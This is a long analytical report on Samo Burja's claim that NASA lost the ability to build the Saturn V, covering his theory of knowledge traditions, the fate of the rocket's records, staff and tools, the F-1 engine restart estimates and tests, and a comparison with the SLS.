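# Samo Burja's claim that NASA lost the ability to build the Saturn V, and what it implies for AI

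## What did Burja claim about the Saturn V, and why does it matter to his theory?

The Saturn V was the three-stage rocket that sent the Apollo astronauts to the Moon. Its first stage had five F-1 engines, built by Rocketdyne. NASA flew 13 Saturn Vs from 1967 to 1973, and nobody has built one since. According to the technology outlet New Atlas, those 13 rockets and 19 smaller Saturns took the work of 20,000 private firms and more than 300,000 people across the United States.

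Samo Burja, a sociologist who studies how institutions work and decay, founded Bismarck Analysis, a political risk consulting firm in San Francisco, according to the Foresight Institute's *Samo Burja* page. He uses the Saturn V's engines as an example of a rich, modern society losing know-how even though it kept records.

The popular claim is that NASA has lost the ability to build the Saturn V. That can mean several things, and it may be true in one sense and false in another. The *design record* is the drawings, specifications, test data and instructions that survive on paper or film. *Production capability* is the people, tools, suppliers and know-how needed to make the same thing again now. *Functional capability* is the ability to do the same job with any design, which for the Saturn V means sending a crew and its equipment to the Moon. An organization can easily have one of these without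 the others. For example, a museum may own every drawing of a steam locomotive but employ nobody who could cast its cylinders, while a railway with neither the drawings nor a foundry can pull the same train with a diesel.

### What he has said, and how strongly

Burja's plainest statement about the rocket is in *Intellectual dark matter*, a short video for the education company Big Think, where he says that manufacturing a Saturn V engine today would require "a major reengineering effort by NASA". He explains that thousands of subcontractors made the engine's individual pieces, and that those companies are gone even if the blueprints survive. New components, he says, would not come out to the same tolerance (the margin by which a part may stray from its specified dimensions). So he allows that the design record may exist but denies that the production capability does. He does not discuss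 functional capability. He also describes rebuilding the engine as a major effort, perhaps a very large one, but not as impossible.

Burja offers the engine as an example of what he calls technical debt. Programmers usually use the term for the extra work that a shortcut creates later. Burja uses it for cases where somebody solves a hard problem and other people build on the solution without understanding it, so the original understanding can disappear while everyone still relies on the result. Later in the video he discusses a second type of knowledge, which can't be documented at all, such as how a dancer spins, how a basketball player throws or how a world-class surgeon uses their hands. The two types overlap in the engine example, since he mentions "very skilled individuals" among the things that are hard to replicate, but the example is mainly about knowledge scattered across thousands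 of firms. Somebody could in principle have collected and written down much of that knowledge, but not the surgeon's skill, so a society that wanted to guard against both losses would need a different remedy for each.

Burja words the claim more strongly in the 2020 version of *Great Founder Theory*, the book-length manuscript that sets out his general theory. In a chapter titled "How Social Engineering Drives Technology", he writes that the NASA of today "can no longer" build what it once did, whereas in the video he says it "would take a major effort". It is also unclear what he means by "what it once did". If he means the same rocket, the claim is about production capability and, apart from emphasis, agrees with the video. If he means an equally good rocket or programme, the claim is about functional capability, and a different rocket that did the job would refute it.

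Two other passages in the manuscript are relevant. In the introduction, Burja calls NASA under Wernher von Braun the only organisation to have reached the Moon. By 2020 only NASA had landed people there, but Soviet and Chinese probes had also landed. The description also overstates von Braun's role. He directed the Marshall Space Flight Center, the part of NASA responsible for the Saturn V, while James Webb ran the agency for most of the 1960s. In the chapter "Intellectual Dark Matter", Burja uses as an example the Apollo 11 engines that Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, recovered from the sea. These were F-1 engines from a Saturn V, although Burja does not name the rocket in any of the three passages.

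An earlier draft of *Great Founder Theory*, from August 2018, already has chapters on social technology, traditions of knowledge and the succession problem (Burja, 2018). Its table of contents lists no chapter called "Intellectual Dark Matter" or "How Social Engineering Drives Technology". Burja had the main parts of the theory in place before he added those two chapters, which suggests that the rocket was always an illustration of the theory rather than its foundation.

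The same month, Burja presented the general argument in public, in a talk announced for August 23 at the Foresight Institute, a non-profit that supports ambitious technology. The institute's *New Strengthening Civilization video* (2018) newsletter lists the talk, "Civilization: Institutions, Knowledge and the Future", among that year's monthly salons. In outline, Burja argues that a civilisation stores the knowledge it needs to renew itself in its institutions and systems of production. He says that history gives no assurance that these won't collapse, and that new technology removes some risks while adding others. The institute's summary of the talk does not mention the Saturn V.

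### From a founder to a dead tradition

In Burja's theory, losses like this are normal. He argues that material technology depends on social technology, his term for the know-how of building companies, governments and other organisations. People who know how to build an aeroplane cannot do so for long without a working firm, so when the organisation fails, the ability to build the aeroplane is eventually lost too.

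In Burja's theory, a working institution needs a founder able to design it. He thinks such institutions are rare, and one chapter of the 2018 draft is titled "Functional Institutions are the Exception". A working institution can carry what he calls a *tradition of knowledge*, which he defines in the essay "On the Loss and Preservation of Knowledge" as a body of knowledge that multiple generations of scholars or practitioners have worked on consecutively and successfully. Examples include a school of philosophy, the craft of making wooden toy horses, and senior engineers' sense of how a codebase really works.

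When the founder leaves, a successor has to take over both the position and the skill. A title and an office are enough to pass on the position, but the skill is harder. Burja gives the example of a toy-horse maker who writes instructions for his apprentices. He describes the motions of the tool without realising that the pressure of his hand matters just as much. The apprentices learn the motions and may teach them to others in good faith. Burja says they have *counterfeit understanding*, meaning that they and their examiners think they understand when they don't. An outsider sees no change because the workshop, the written instructions and the job titles are all still there.

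A tradition escapes this only if people work at it. Burja lists several things that they have to hand on besides the content itself. One is a way of checking new work against reality. Another is a way of catching copying errors; his example is the Torah scribe who restarts a scroll after a single mistake. The most important are the *generating principles*, the methods of thought that produced the knowledge in the first place. Students who have them can extend the tradition and also work out again whatever has dropped out of it. Students without them can only repeat, and since no generation copies perfectly, what they repeat gets worse. Burja puts most trust in chains of masters and apprentices, and cites Kongō Gumi, a Japanese construction firm that he dates to the year 578, whose owners adopted sons-in-law into the family as apprentices and heirs. (The firm became a subsidiary of a larger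 builder in 2006, which rather supports another of his points, that an institution and the tradition it maintains are distinct things.)

Burja expects the objection that an organisation with physical products cannot fool itself for long. He replies that it is probably easier to teach someone to coach Little League baseball than to manufacture a precision machine tool. That is likely true, but it concerns how hard a skill is to teach, and counterfeit understanding is most common where a skill is hard to check. A machine tool that cuts badly is much easier to spot than a bad coach, and a faulty rocket engine on a test stand is easier still. But this check works only while somebody keeps building and firing engines. After production stops, nobody's understanding of the F-1 is tested, and an engineer can remain confident that the firm could make another one without ever having to show it.

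Burja sorts traditions by how well the transfer went:

- A *living* tradition has passed to people who comprehend it, or its founders are still alive and practising. Its content need not be fully accurate. Cryptography is his example.
- A *dead* tradition has passed on its outward forms, such as texts, without the full understanding of how to practise it. Burja's examples are scholars who can recite Aristotle but cannot argue as Aristotle did, and monks who chant the instructions for meditation instead of meditating.
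- A *lost* tradition has not passed on at all. The people who had the knowledge died without successors or any substantial record. Burja's examples are numerous schools of thought in ancient China and the theology of the Cathars, a medieval Christian sect. He writes that only the Cathars' critics preserved their theology, which overstates the loss, since a few Cathar writings survive, among them the *Book of the Two Principles*.

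### Intellectual dark matter

If an institution can lose so much knowledge while looking the same from outside, outsiders must never have seen much of that knowledge. Burja calls it intellectual dark matter. Astronomers infer unseen mass from the motion of galaxies, which would fly apart if they contained only visible matter. Burja similarly infers that institutions rely on unseen knowledge, because publicly visible knowledge alone could not hold them together.

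He names three main kinds. *Lost* knowledge is what people once had and no longer have. *Proprietary* knowledge is what its owners keep to themselves, mainly trade secrets. *Tacit* knowledge is know-how that people learn by practice and have not written down, or cannot fully write down.

Burja's example of tacit knowledge is the Bessemer process. In the 1850s the English inventor Henry Bessemer patented a way of making steel by blowing air through molten iron. He sold licences to ironmasters, who could not get it to work, and eventually succeeded at a steelworks of his own. Much of the licensees' trouble came from phosphorus in their iron, not from a skill that the patent had left out. Bessemer had happened to experiment with iron that contained very little phosphorus, and he didn't know that this mattered. Once chemists had found the cause, they could explain it in a sentence. Some of what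 passes for tacit knowledge is a condition that nobody recorded because nobody knew it mattered. An old engine could also depend on such conditions, in an alloy or a cleaning bath, and even the most careful record-keeper would have missed them.

In a comment on Burja's post, a reader pointed out a weakness in inferring hidden knowledge from success. Discussing an investment fund open only to its current and former staff and their families, the reader asked how anyone could rule out luck or fraud, since fraud would look exactly like intellectual dark matter. The objection is fair in general, but it has little force against the Saturn programme, which launched 32 rockets without losing a payload, according to New Atlas. People in the programme knew how to do this, though it is unclear how much of their knowledge is missing from the files.

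Janet Vertesi, a Princeton sociologist who spent years observing NASA's science teams from the inside, provides independent evidence for the mechanism Burja describes. The Planetary Society's *How NASA remembers—and forgets* (2025), a podcast interview with Vertesi, starts from the observation that no single person knows how to build a spaceship. Vertesi fears that indiscriminate firings at the agency would destroy institutional knowledge that it could not easily rebuild. Like Burja in the video, she locates this knowledge more in the group and its working relations than in any one expert. Her fieldwork concerns recent missions, so it does not settle what happened with the Saturn V.

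### Is the Saturn V a dead tradition?

The Saturn V now fits Burja's definition of a dead tradition quite well, because later engineers inherited the drawings but not the full understanding of how to carry them out. In this report's terms, a dead tradition is roughly a design record without a production capability. The Saturn V is not a lost tradition, which would have left no substantial record, because much of the rocket's paperwork survives. It does not seem to be a living one either. Some of its builders outlived the programme by decades, but surviving founders keep a tradition living only if they still practise it, and none of them was building F-1 engines.

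The Saturn V doesn't fit the theory perfectly, however, because a tradition of knowledge spans generations by definition, and one generation of engineers designed, built and flew the rocket within about fifteen years. Strictly speaking, it may never have been a tradition of its own. It was a product of a longer tradition of building large liquid-fuelled rockets, which von Braun's team began in Germany in the 1930s and American engineers continued after Apollo with the Space Shuttle's main engines. Burja remarks that there are traditions within traditions, so the F-1 engine could count either as a dead tradition or as a discontinued model within the living tradition of building rocket engines.

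In Burja's theory, knowledge dies because succession fails inside an institution that is supposed to keep it. But NASA ended production of the F-1 rather than trying and failing to pass on the craft of building it, and the subcontractors in the video disappeared or moved on to other work after their customer stopped ordering. A decision like that can destroy know-how as thoroughly as decay does, and Burja would add that institutions sometimes disguise a lost ability as a change of purpose. Still, the case supports his account of succession only if NASA was trying to keep the knowledge, or would have kept it had the agency been healthier. Otherwise, it supports the simpler claim that people forget how to make things they no longer make.

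The two wordings of the claim also differ on whether the generating principles survive. Engineers can re-engineer an old engine only if they understand combustion, metals and testing well enough to rediscover what workers in the vanished machine shops knew. "A major reengineering effort" therefore implies that the principles survive and only the particulars are lost. "Can no longer build" fits better with the principles being lost too, which would be far more serious because no quantity of drawings could restore them.

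## What survived when Saturn V production ended, and what did not?

NASA decided to stop making the Saturn V almost five years before it flew the last one. *On this day in space! Aug. 1, 1968* (Weitering) dates the end of production to that day and puts the total at 15 rockets. The last flight put the Skylab space station into orbit on May 14, 1973, according to *Stages to Saturn* (Bilstein, 1980), NASA's own history of the rocket. In August 1968 only two Saturn Vs had flown, neither with a crew, and the first Moon landing was almost a year away.

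The decision was NASA's, at a time when James Webb still ran the agency, and the reason was money. President Johnson faced a deficit of $25 billion and a war in Vietnam that cost $2 billion a month. According to American Spacecraft's *Years of Uncertainty, 1967-1969*, a history of the Skylab programme, he accepted large cuts in nondefence spending. The Moon landing itself kept its support, as a promise not yet fulfilled, but the plans for afterwards did not. The main customer for more Saturn Vs would have been the Apollo Applications Program, which planned to use Apollo hardware for space stations and further lunar missions. One of its schedules from 1966 had 19 Saturn V launches, and the schedule of October 1967 had seven. Its budget for 1968 shrank from a request of $454 million to $253 million. (Weitering writes that Congress removed nearly three-quarters of Johnson's money for "the Apollo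 program", which probably refers to Apollo Applications as well.)

So the people who could build the rocket were still at work when the orders stopped. The papers, the people and the tools that carried the knowledge each fared differently afterwards.

### The lost blueprints

In *Mining the Sky* (1996), the planetary scientist John Lewis wrote that he had looked for the Saturn V plans several years earlier without finding them, and concluded that they had "evidently been 'lost'". Moon Hoax Debunked's *How is it possible that the Saturn V blueprints have been lost?* quotes the passage and describes how people who believe NASA faked the landings used such reports as evidence that the rocket never worked. Another report from the time, by James Collier, was about the lunar module, which a different company had built. Lewis's only evidence was his failed search, which is weak evidence that anyone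 destroyed the plans.

The usual rebuttal comes from Paul Shawcross of NASA's Office of Inspector General. He said that the Marshall Space Flight Center had the blueprints on microfilm, that the Federal Archives in East Point, near Atlanta, had 2,900 cubic feet of Saturn documents, and that Rocketdyne had dozens of volumes about its engines. Space.com reported his comments in March 2000, and *Why are there no Saturn 5 rocket plans?* (2008), an Ask MetaFilter discussion, reproduces them.

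*Thunder in a bottle*, a 2006 article in The Space Review, suggests that neither side was quite right. Its writer visited the National Archives near Atlanta and the archives at Marshall, Kennedy Space Center, Houston and Fort Worth, and found hundreds of thousands of pages, with considerable gaps, but nothing close to a complete set of blueprints. A complete set had never existed in one place. Contractors produced much of the technical documentation and kept it at their own plants, and they had no duty to preserve it after a contract ended unless the contract said so. The companies that built the first and second stages did not share their documentation with each other, and NASA did not collect it all at the end. The article compares this to the Air Force buying a fighter plane, which comes with maintenance and repair manuals but not the detailed papers on how to build it.

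The word "blueprint" also covers only the drawings, so the claim that NASA has Saturn V blueprints could be true even if most of the calculations, material specifications and assembly instructions were missing.

A form that Marshall submitted in 1991, NASA's *Request for Records Disposition Authority*, may explain why Shawcross and the article's writer gave such different impressions. Marshall asked to keep permanently a little under 300 cubic feet of the Saturn project files then stored in Atlanta, mainly progress reports, managers' correspondence, specifications and some drawings. It proposed to destroy more than 2,500 cubic feet in January 1997, including component logbooks, inspection and calibration records, parts lists, contractors' test reports and hundreds of boxes on changes to the rocket's configuration. Marshall kept the files it thought historically significant, which was reasonable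 for historians, but someone who wanted to build the rocket again would have had more use for the files it proposed to destroy.

Together the two lots come close to Shawcross's 2,900 cubic feet, so in 2000 he may have been describing the collection as it stood before 1997. One participant in the Ask MetaFilter discussion points to a 1993 space FAQ that gave the same answer, so the figure could be that old. The form records only a plan, so it doesn't prove that the destruction happened, but a rough calculation suggests that it did. Archivists commonly estimate 2,000 to 2,500 pages per cubic foot, so 2,900 cubic feet would hold about six or seven million pages and 290 cubic feet about 600,000 or 700,000. The writer who visited the archive estimated hundreds of thousands, which is closer to the smaller figure.

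The records listed in the National Archives at Atlanta's *Description of Records of the National Aeronautics and Space Administration* also resemble those that Marshall wanted to keep. Most of the Saturn entries are correspondence, progress reports, meeting minutes and test reports. Many include engineering drawings, usually mixed in with memos, and the engine files include operations manuals and studies of possible improvements. An engineer could learn a great deal from these records about why the rocket was designed as it was, but much less about how a machinist made a given valve.

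The University of Alabama in Huntsville (UAH) did better by starting early. It had a contract to gather material for the history that Bilstein eventually wrote, and its researchers interviewed participants and obtained papers from contractors, particularly about the second stage. UAH's *Box 26*, a page from the catalogue of its Saturn V collection, includes a list of that stage's documentation dated April 12, 1968, less than four months before production ended. While a programme is running, the contractors still have their files and somebody can answer questions about them. By 1979, according to Bilstein, many of the technical manuals were already lost or dispersed. But UAH was collecting for a history, and its boxes contain brochures, press kits and biographies alongside the drawings, so starting early did not by itself produce a manufacturing record.

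### What the engineers wrote down

Burja's account of succession depends partly on whether anyone tried to keep the knowledge, and Rocketdyne did try for the F-1 engine. Its F-1 Production Knowledge Retention Program filled twenty volumes, according to an inventory cited by The Space Review. They covered the valves, electrical cables, insulation, engine assembly and checking, and the rings of the injector, which sprays propellant into the combustion chamber. Shawcross dated the effort to the late 1960s and said it also covered the J-2, the engine of the upper stages, which would explain his figure of "dozens of volumes".

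Rocketdyne also tried to record knowledge that no one had written down. Interviewers taped the people who had designed and built the engine, asking which parts had been hard to produce and what tricks they had learned from building engine after engine. These interviews are the best evidence against the idea that NASA and its contractors carelessly let everything be lost.

Interviews, though, have the same limit as the toy-horse maker's instructions, since people cannot describe what they don't notice themselves doing. Nobody had to build an F-1 from the twenty volumes, so nobody found out what was missing from them. Gary (2003), in a message to a space mailing list, contrasts the F-1 with a Japanese temple that people periodically burn down and rebuild to pass the know-how to the next generation. He seems to mean the Ise Grand Shrine, which carpenters rebuild every twenty years, dismantling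 the old buildings rather than burning them. A carpenter who learns at one rebuilding can direct the next, whereas Rocketdyne's interviewers were writing for a later team that might never exist.

Marshall's own effort was broader. *Retention and Application of Saturn Experiences to Future Programs* (Brown and Milly, 1971) reviewed 1,264 reports of problems in the Saturn programme, most of them about faults that could have killed someone, ended a mission or stopped a launch. Removing duplicates and unverified failures left 422 entries, each with a cause, an effect and any suggestions. Design accounted for 29 percent of the problems, human error for 25 percent, manufacturing for 21 percent, procedures for 21 percent and maintenance for 4 percent. Drawings mainly record a design, so even a perfect set would have helped little with most of these problems.

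Brown and Milly also described 52 inspection techniques that engineers had developed or refined for the Saturns. They gave addresses and telephone numbers for the offices concerned, including one at Rocketdyne's plant in California, so that readers could ask for more detail. In 1971, a designer on the next programme could call these offices. But because the entries were partly a guide to whom to ask, they became less useful as those people left.

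### People, tools and parts

In 1992 Rocketdyne surveyed its engineering, quality control and manufacturing staff and found that 248 people with F-1 experience still worked for the company. Another 76 had retired but would be available. A March 1992 conference paper by B. W. Shelton of Marshall and T. Murphy of Rocketdyne gives a higher figure of 300 active staff, possibly because the figure includes people with experience of testing and flight operations as well as production.

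Either number is large for a product that NASA had cancelled 24 years earlier, but the number was about to fall quickly. An engineer who was 30 in 1968 was 54 in 1992 and 68 in 2006, when The Space Review warned that far fewer people with F-1 experience were left. The count also doesn't show what these people remembered, or whether they included the welders and machinists whose tricks had mattered.

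A popular account, Vice's *Saturn V Got Us To the Moon, and Then Disappeared*, suggests that NASA lost the knowledge of a handful of men at Marshall who understood how the whole rocket fitted together, and whose papers may now be in somebody's basement. The writer admits that this is speculation. Bilstein, who had access to the participants, found it hard to credit individuals because most of the major decisions and breakthroughs came from large teams. If he is right, breaking up those teams was the more serious loss.

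The tools were lost before the people were. Building a Saturn V stage required jigs that could hold fuel tanks ten metres across, and the contractors had made many such tools for this rocket alone. When the work ended, they wanted the floor space for other jobs, so they scrapped the jigs, either immediately or after storing them for a while. This was all done before the mid-1970s, according to The Space Review. A firm that wanted to build the rocket again would first have to produce new drawings for the tools and then make them.

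Shawcross thought that the "real problem" was the hundreds of thousands of parts that nobody manufactures any more. Shelton and Murphy reported that suppliers existed for all the major parts of the F-1 engine. These statements are compatible because Shawcross was talking about the entire rocket, down to its smallest components, while Shelton and Murphy were talking about the large pieces of one engine. A supplier who can make a suitable pump housing also need not have made the original. A participant in *Why are there no Saturn 5 rocket plans?* says that an exact copy would require new factories to make obsolete goods, such as 1960s transistors and obscure aerospace fasteners.

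Few people would want an exact copy anyway. Welding methods and alloys have improved since the 1960s, and computer-controlled machines cut parts more accurately. Some of the old materials are no longer acceptable; Shelton and Murphy, for example, wanted to replace the engine's asbestos. A sensible manufacturer would therefore change the design, and each change would make the old drawings and tricks a little less relevant.

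Finished hardware survived better than the means of making it. Five F-1 engines were in storage at NASA's Michoud factory in New Orleans, and museums had others that engineers could take apart. Three Saturn Vs are on public display, although NASA built the one in Huntsville for ground tests. Engineers can get the shape of every part from a surviving engine, but not the order of assembly or the number of parts that inspectors rejected.

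### The 1992 estimate for restarting the F-1

Rocketdyne counted its staff as part of a study of what it would cost to make the engine again. In 1989 President George H. W. Bush had proposed the Space Exploration Initiative, a plan to return to the Moon. The plan had lost its political support by 1992, but NASA went on comparing possible rockets for it, and a senior study recommended bringing back the F-1A, an improved F-1 with about a fifth more thrust. Rocketdyne had already demonstrated the improvements on two engines. *Independent Review of the Failure Modes of F-1 Engine and Propellants System*, a NASA technical report, came out of the same renewed interest in the engine.

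Rocketdyne estimated that reopening the F-1 production line would cost $315 million, about 18 percent of the $1.77 billion it estimated for the engine's original eight-year development (both in 1991 dollars). Each new engine would cost $15 million if NASA ordered at least 40 and took 10 to 12 a year. Including the restart, 40 engines would cost $915 million, or about $23 million each, and would be enough for eight Saturn Vs at five engines per rocket.

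The estimate was low mainly because Rocketdyne assumed it would not have to relearn everything. In the original programme, it tested the equivalent of 56 development engines and ran 2,771 single-engine firings across development and production. For the restart, it budgeted $100 million for four test engines and a spare. That might have been enough if the surviving people and papers preserved what the first programme had taught. But if some unrecorded condition had changed, as with the phosphorus in Bessemer's iron, the company would have discovered this on the test stand and needed more engines.

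The $315 million also apparently did not include getting the test stands working again. Shelton and Murphy included test facilities and estimated about $500 million, according to the summary of their paper that Gary reproduces. That is 28 percent of the development cost, and it raises the average cost per engine for 40 engines to $27.5 million, assuming both estimates are in roughly the same dollars.

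Rocketdyne also had a financial interest in the estimate, because it would have won the contract. But it had restarted production of the Delta rocket's engines in 1989, after a gap of 21 years, and the Atlas rocket's engines had also returned to production after a similar gap. These precedents make the estimate credible but don't confirm it, because the F-1 was much larger than either engine. NASA never placed an order, so nobody learned whether $315 million would have been enough.

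The decision not to restart production is poor evidence that the company couldn't have done it. In 2005 dollars, an F-1A from a batch of 40 would have cost about $32 million, including the restart. A disposable version of the Space Shuttle's main engine would have cost about $40 million and produced less than a quarter of the thrust, though it burns hydrogen and so gets more push from each kilogram of propellant. But a third candidate, the RS-68, had no restart cost because it was already in production for another rocket when NASA was choosing engines for a new Moon rocket in 2006.

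### What NASA could still do in 1992

These figures are for the engine alone. A new Saturn V would also have needed three stages, upper-stage engines, a guidance system and launch facilities, and NASA had cut down the rocket's launch towers in the 1970s to suit the Shuttle. The capability to produce the whole rocket had clearly lapsed by 1992. F-1 production had lapsed too, in the sense that nobody could have ordered an engine for delivery, but Rocketdyne had a plausible plan for restoring it while enough of the old staff were still around. Part of the design record survived, and it was much better for the engines than for the rest of the rocket.

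NASA also lost the ability to send people to the Moon, though not as soon as production ended. In 1975 it still had two unused Saturn Vs in storage, so in principle it could have sent another crew, though it could no longer build the rocket. By 1992 those rockets were museum pieces and the Shuttle could not leave low Earth orbit. A complete set of blueprints would not have changed this, because the gap arose from NASA not replacing the Saturn V. Its engineers still knew how to design such a rocket. In March 1992 two of them at Marshall, Stephen Cook and Uwe Hueter, presented outlines of two rockets that could each lift about 250 tons into low orbit, roughly double what NASA had required of the Saturn V. Both designs used the F-1A engine, and NASA built neither.

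## What happened when engineers tried to rebuild old technology?

Nobody has tried to build another Saturn V, so Burja's claim has never been tested directly. The closest cases are NASA's work on a single part of the F-1 engine in 2012 and 2013, its construction of a new Moon rocket largely from Space Shuttle parts, and the remanufacture of FOGBANK, a secret material used in American nuclear warheads. Of these, only FOGBANK had to be reproduced exactly.

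### Firing part of an F-1 again

In 2012 NASA wanted stronger boosters for later versions of the Space Launch System (SLS), its new heavy rocket. Engineers at Marshall, who were born after the F-1 last flew, pulled out the engine's drawings and data packages and studied one they had in storage. SpaceRef's *NASA Engineers Resurrect And Test Mighty F-1 Engine Gas Generator* (2013), a status report on the project, describes most of what they did next. They concentrated on the gas generator, a small burner whose exhaust drives the engine's propellant pumps, because it would fit in Marshall's laboratories. They removed one from their own engine and another, in almost pristine condition, from an engine at the Smithsonian. After cleaning the parts, they scanned them with structured light, which measures a surface by projecting patterns onto it, and 3D-printed a few new pieces for the test. On January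 10, 2013, they fired the gas generator, which produced about 31,000 pounds of force.

They needed the scans because the drawings did not fully describe the engine. 3D Systems' *NASA achieves precise 3D reconstruction of the Apollo F‑1 engine* mentions incomplete blueprints, more than 400 major parts and a worry about reassembling the engine correctly. 3D Systems sells scanning and has an interest in emphasising such gaps, but Ars Technica also reported in 2013 that workers had built each F-1 by hand and that each had undocumented quirks. Scanning a surviving engine recorded what the welders and fitters had actually made, which could differ from what the designers had drawn.

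The team scanned the outside of the assembled engine, took it apart, scanned the pieces and reassembled the scans on a computer. They could then measure internal spaces that no instrument could reach in the intact engine. Engineers can get the exact shape of an odd-looking bracket from a scan, but not the reason for that shape. Paul Gradl and Robert Black of Marshall presented the scanning work at an industry meeting in August 2012, in a talk called *Resurrecting the F-1*.

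The engineers also had little experience with the F-1's kerosene fuel, because NASA's younger engineers had mostly worked on hydrogen engines. In NASA's *World’s Most Powerful Engine Blazes Path for Space Launch System Advanced Propulsion*, Marshall's head of propulsion calls kerosene and liquid oxygen "a propellant we haven't tested with in some time". Another manager says hands-on work makes staff "smart buyers" of industry's products. So the firings were partly training, which is how Burja would want an institution to maintain a tradition.

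### The F-1B booster

While NASA was preparing its tests, Rocketdyne and Dynetics, an engineering company in Huntsville, were already proposing to build SLS boosters with two modernised F-1s each, called F-1Bs. Bergin (2012), in *Dynetics and PWR aiming to liquidize SLS booster competition with F-1 power*, reported the companies' estimate that an SLS with these boosters could put 150 tonnes into orbit, 20 more than NASA required. NASA gave the team a 30-month contract worth $73.3 million, according to Day, in *Burning thunder*. The contract covered a full-size tank as well as engine parts, yet it was worth less than the $100 million Rocketdyne had estimated in 1992 for test engines alone.

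The team planned to redesign the old engine rather than copy it. Day writes that skilled welders had essentially hand-crafted the originals, and that the new designers cut one major section from 5,600 parts to 40 by casting a few large pieces. They also intended to use computer control in place of the old start-up sequence, in which each mechanical step triggered the next. Engineers who studied that sequence marvelled at its cleverness, so they evidently understood it well enough to replace it.

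*Update on Risk Reduction Activities for a Liquid Advanced Booster* (Crocker, 2017) gives Dynetics's account of the results. In February and March 2013, the team ran ten tests with old gas generator hardware, totaling 235 seconds. The gas generator was stable from 63 percent to full power, and its performance agreed with the Apollo data. Rocketdyne then 3D-printed a new injector core, which saved months of machining, and in September 2015 a gas generator with the new injector closely matched the old one's results. The company also took apart an F-1A turbopump, scanned its parts to compare them with the drawings, and cast a new pump casing and turbine blades.

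These successes were with components, and nobody fired a complete F-1B. The valve and the combustor body in the 2015 test still dated from the original programme. The team had planned a much harder test, running the gas generator and turbopump together, but NASA dropped it when funding tightened. When work on the main combustion chamber stopped, its major parts were reportedly drawn and ready for fabrication. Crocker worked for the company that wanted to sell the booster, so that claim deserves some caution. Still, the team worked out what old parts did, changed how to make them and predicted how the new ones would behave. This is good evidence that the generating principles had survived, but rather weaker evidence that Rocketdyne could have resumed production on budget.

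The booster had problems unrelated to lost knowledge. Bergin reported that one SLS design with advanced liquid boosters might accelerate too hard for Orion, the crew capsule. NASA had also removed the kerosene tanks and pipes from the launch pad when it converted the pad for the Shuttle, and would have had to replace them. The SLS kept its solid-fuel boosters.

### A new Moon rocket from Shuttle parts

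The SLS was Congress's choice as much as NASA's. In early 2010, with the Shuttle about to retire, the Obama administration proposed cancelling Constellation, the previous Moon programme. Congress responded with the NASA Authorization Act of 2010, which required NASA to build a heavy rocket and, where practicable, to use existing contracts, workers and Shuttle hardware. Legislators from states with Shuttle factories wanted to protect jobs. They also argued that a scattered workforce would be hard to reassemble, which is close to Burja's argument. Congress wanted the rocket ready to fly by the end of 2016.

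It first flew in November 2022. The rocket has four RS-25 engines, the type that powered the Shuttle, and two solid boosters longer than the Shuttle's. The version now flying compares with the Saturn V as follows:

| | Saturn V | SLS Block 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Decision to build | January 1962 | October 2010 |
| First flight | November 1967 | November 2022 |
| Flights | 13 in five and a half years | 2 in under three and a half years |
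| Payload to low orbit | 118 tonnes | about 95 tonnes |
| Payload towards the Moon | 45 tonnes | about 27 tonnes |
| Spending | $6.4 billion, 1964–73 | about $24 billion up to the first flight |

The spending figures are not adjusted for inflation, and the Saturn V's $6.4 billion would be well over $30 billion today. The SLS therefore did not cost more to develop, but it took twice as long and lifts less. NASA's inspector general estimated in 2022 that each of the first four SLS rockets would cost $2.2 billion, not counting the capsule or ground operations. A Saturn V cost about $110 million to make around 1970, or roughly $0.9 billion in today's money.

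NASA expected reusing Shuttle parts to make the SLS quick and cheap to build. In 2023 its inspector general found about $6 billion in cost increases across the booster and engine contracts, and blamed them partly on the assumption that old hardware would save money. Fitting old components into a new rocket was much more complicated than NASA had expected.

Rocketdyne estimated in 1992 that restarting F-1 production after more than twenty years would cost $315 million in 1991 dollars. The RS-25 engines used on the SLS are a useful check on that estimate. NASA had 16 usable RS-25s left over from the Shuttle, enough for four flights of the SLS, which discards its engines. In November 2015 it signed a $1.16 billion contract to restart production and build six more. Production had lapsed for only a few years, many of the people were still at the company, and the old engines were still running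 on test stands. Even so, the first newly built engine didn't fire until June 2025, and the inspector general put the price of a new engine at about $100 million. The RS-25 is a far more intricate engine and its contract also covered redesign, but the comparison still makes the F-1 estimate look optimistic.

On April 1, 2026, an SLS carried people for the first time. NASA announced that the mission, Artemis II, took three Americans and a Canadian around the Moon and back, farther from Earth than anyone had travelled before. NASA had regained the ability to fly people around the Moon, but by December 2026 it still could not land them there. The SLS cannot send a crew and their lander together, as the Saturn V could, so Artemis depends on landers that private companies are still developing and will launch separately.

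The long gap between flights has also caused trouble. A hydrogen leak and then a helium fault had delayed Artemis II since early February, according to CBS News (2026). Hydrogen also leaked before the 2022 launch and on the Shuttle, which flew often, so lack of practice isn't the whole explanation. But Jared Isaacman, NASA's administrator, considers the flight rate a serious problem. In late February he cancelled a more powerful upper stage and standardized the rocket on a design NASA calls "near Block 1", telling reporters that NASA did not want to turn every rocket "into a work of art", as The Space Review reported. NASA plans to launch every ten months instead of every three years. Repeated production is meant to rebuild the workforce's "muscle memory", according to NASASpaceflight (2026).

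The same announcement changed Artemis III from a landing to a 2027 practice docking in Earth orbit with one or both of the landers. Workers in Florida are already assembling the mission's rocket, and in October they joined the core stage to the boosters (Fairley 2026, *Artemis III SLS Core Stage Joins Boosters at Kennedy*).

### Could not, or had no reason to?

NASA may have built a weaker rocket because it could no longer build the Saturn V. Or it may have had no reason to build the Saturn V again, since nobody in 2010 wanted a 1960s rocket and Congress wanted work for the Shuttle's factories.

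Burja's reply to the second reading is *purported change of purpose*, the term for when an institution hides a lost ability by presenting the loss as a choice. Burja's example is a country that has forgotten how to make swords. Its leaders say they don't need swords because combat now favours spears, and they may keep saying so until an army with swords conquers them. By analogy, NASA would be hiding that it can no longer make F-1s by saying that it prefers Shuttle engines.

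This does happen, but the idea is hard to test, because any decision not to make something could be a disguise. Several kinds of evidence would help:

- The order of events. If the choice came while the ability was intact, it was not a cover for losing it. NASA stopped ordering Saturn Vs in 1968, with the production teams still at work.
- What happens when somebody pays for an attempt. The F-1B team's components worked, and the project shrank when the money did. A failed engine would have supported Burja.
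- What engineers wrote privately. Memos from 2010 admitting that Rocketdyne could not make the engine, alongside public statements that NASA did not want it, would be close to proof. No such memos have come to light.
- How well the substitute works. If spears win battles, the country really has changed its purpose. The SLS does only part of the Saturn V's job, so here the evidence favours Burja somewhat.

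The slower schedule is weaker evidence of lost knowledge than it seems, because NASA would have built slowly on its recent budget even if it had forgotten nothing. Its share of federal spending peaked at more than 4 percent in 1966 and has been less than half a percent in most years since 2010.

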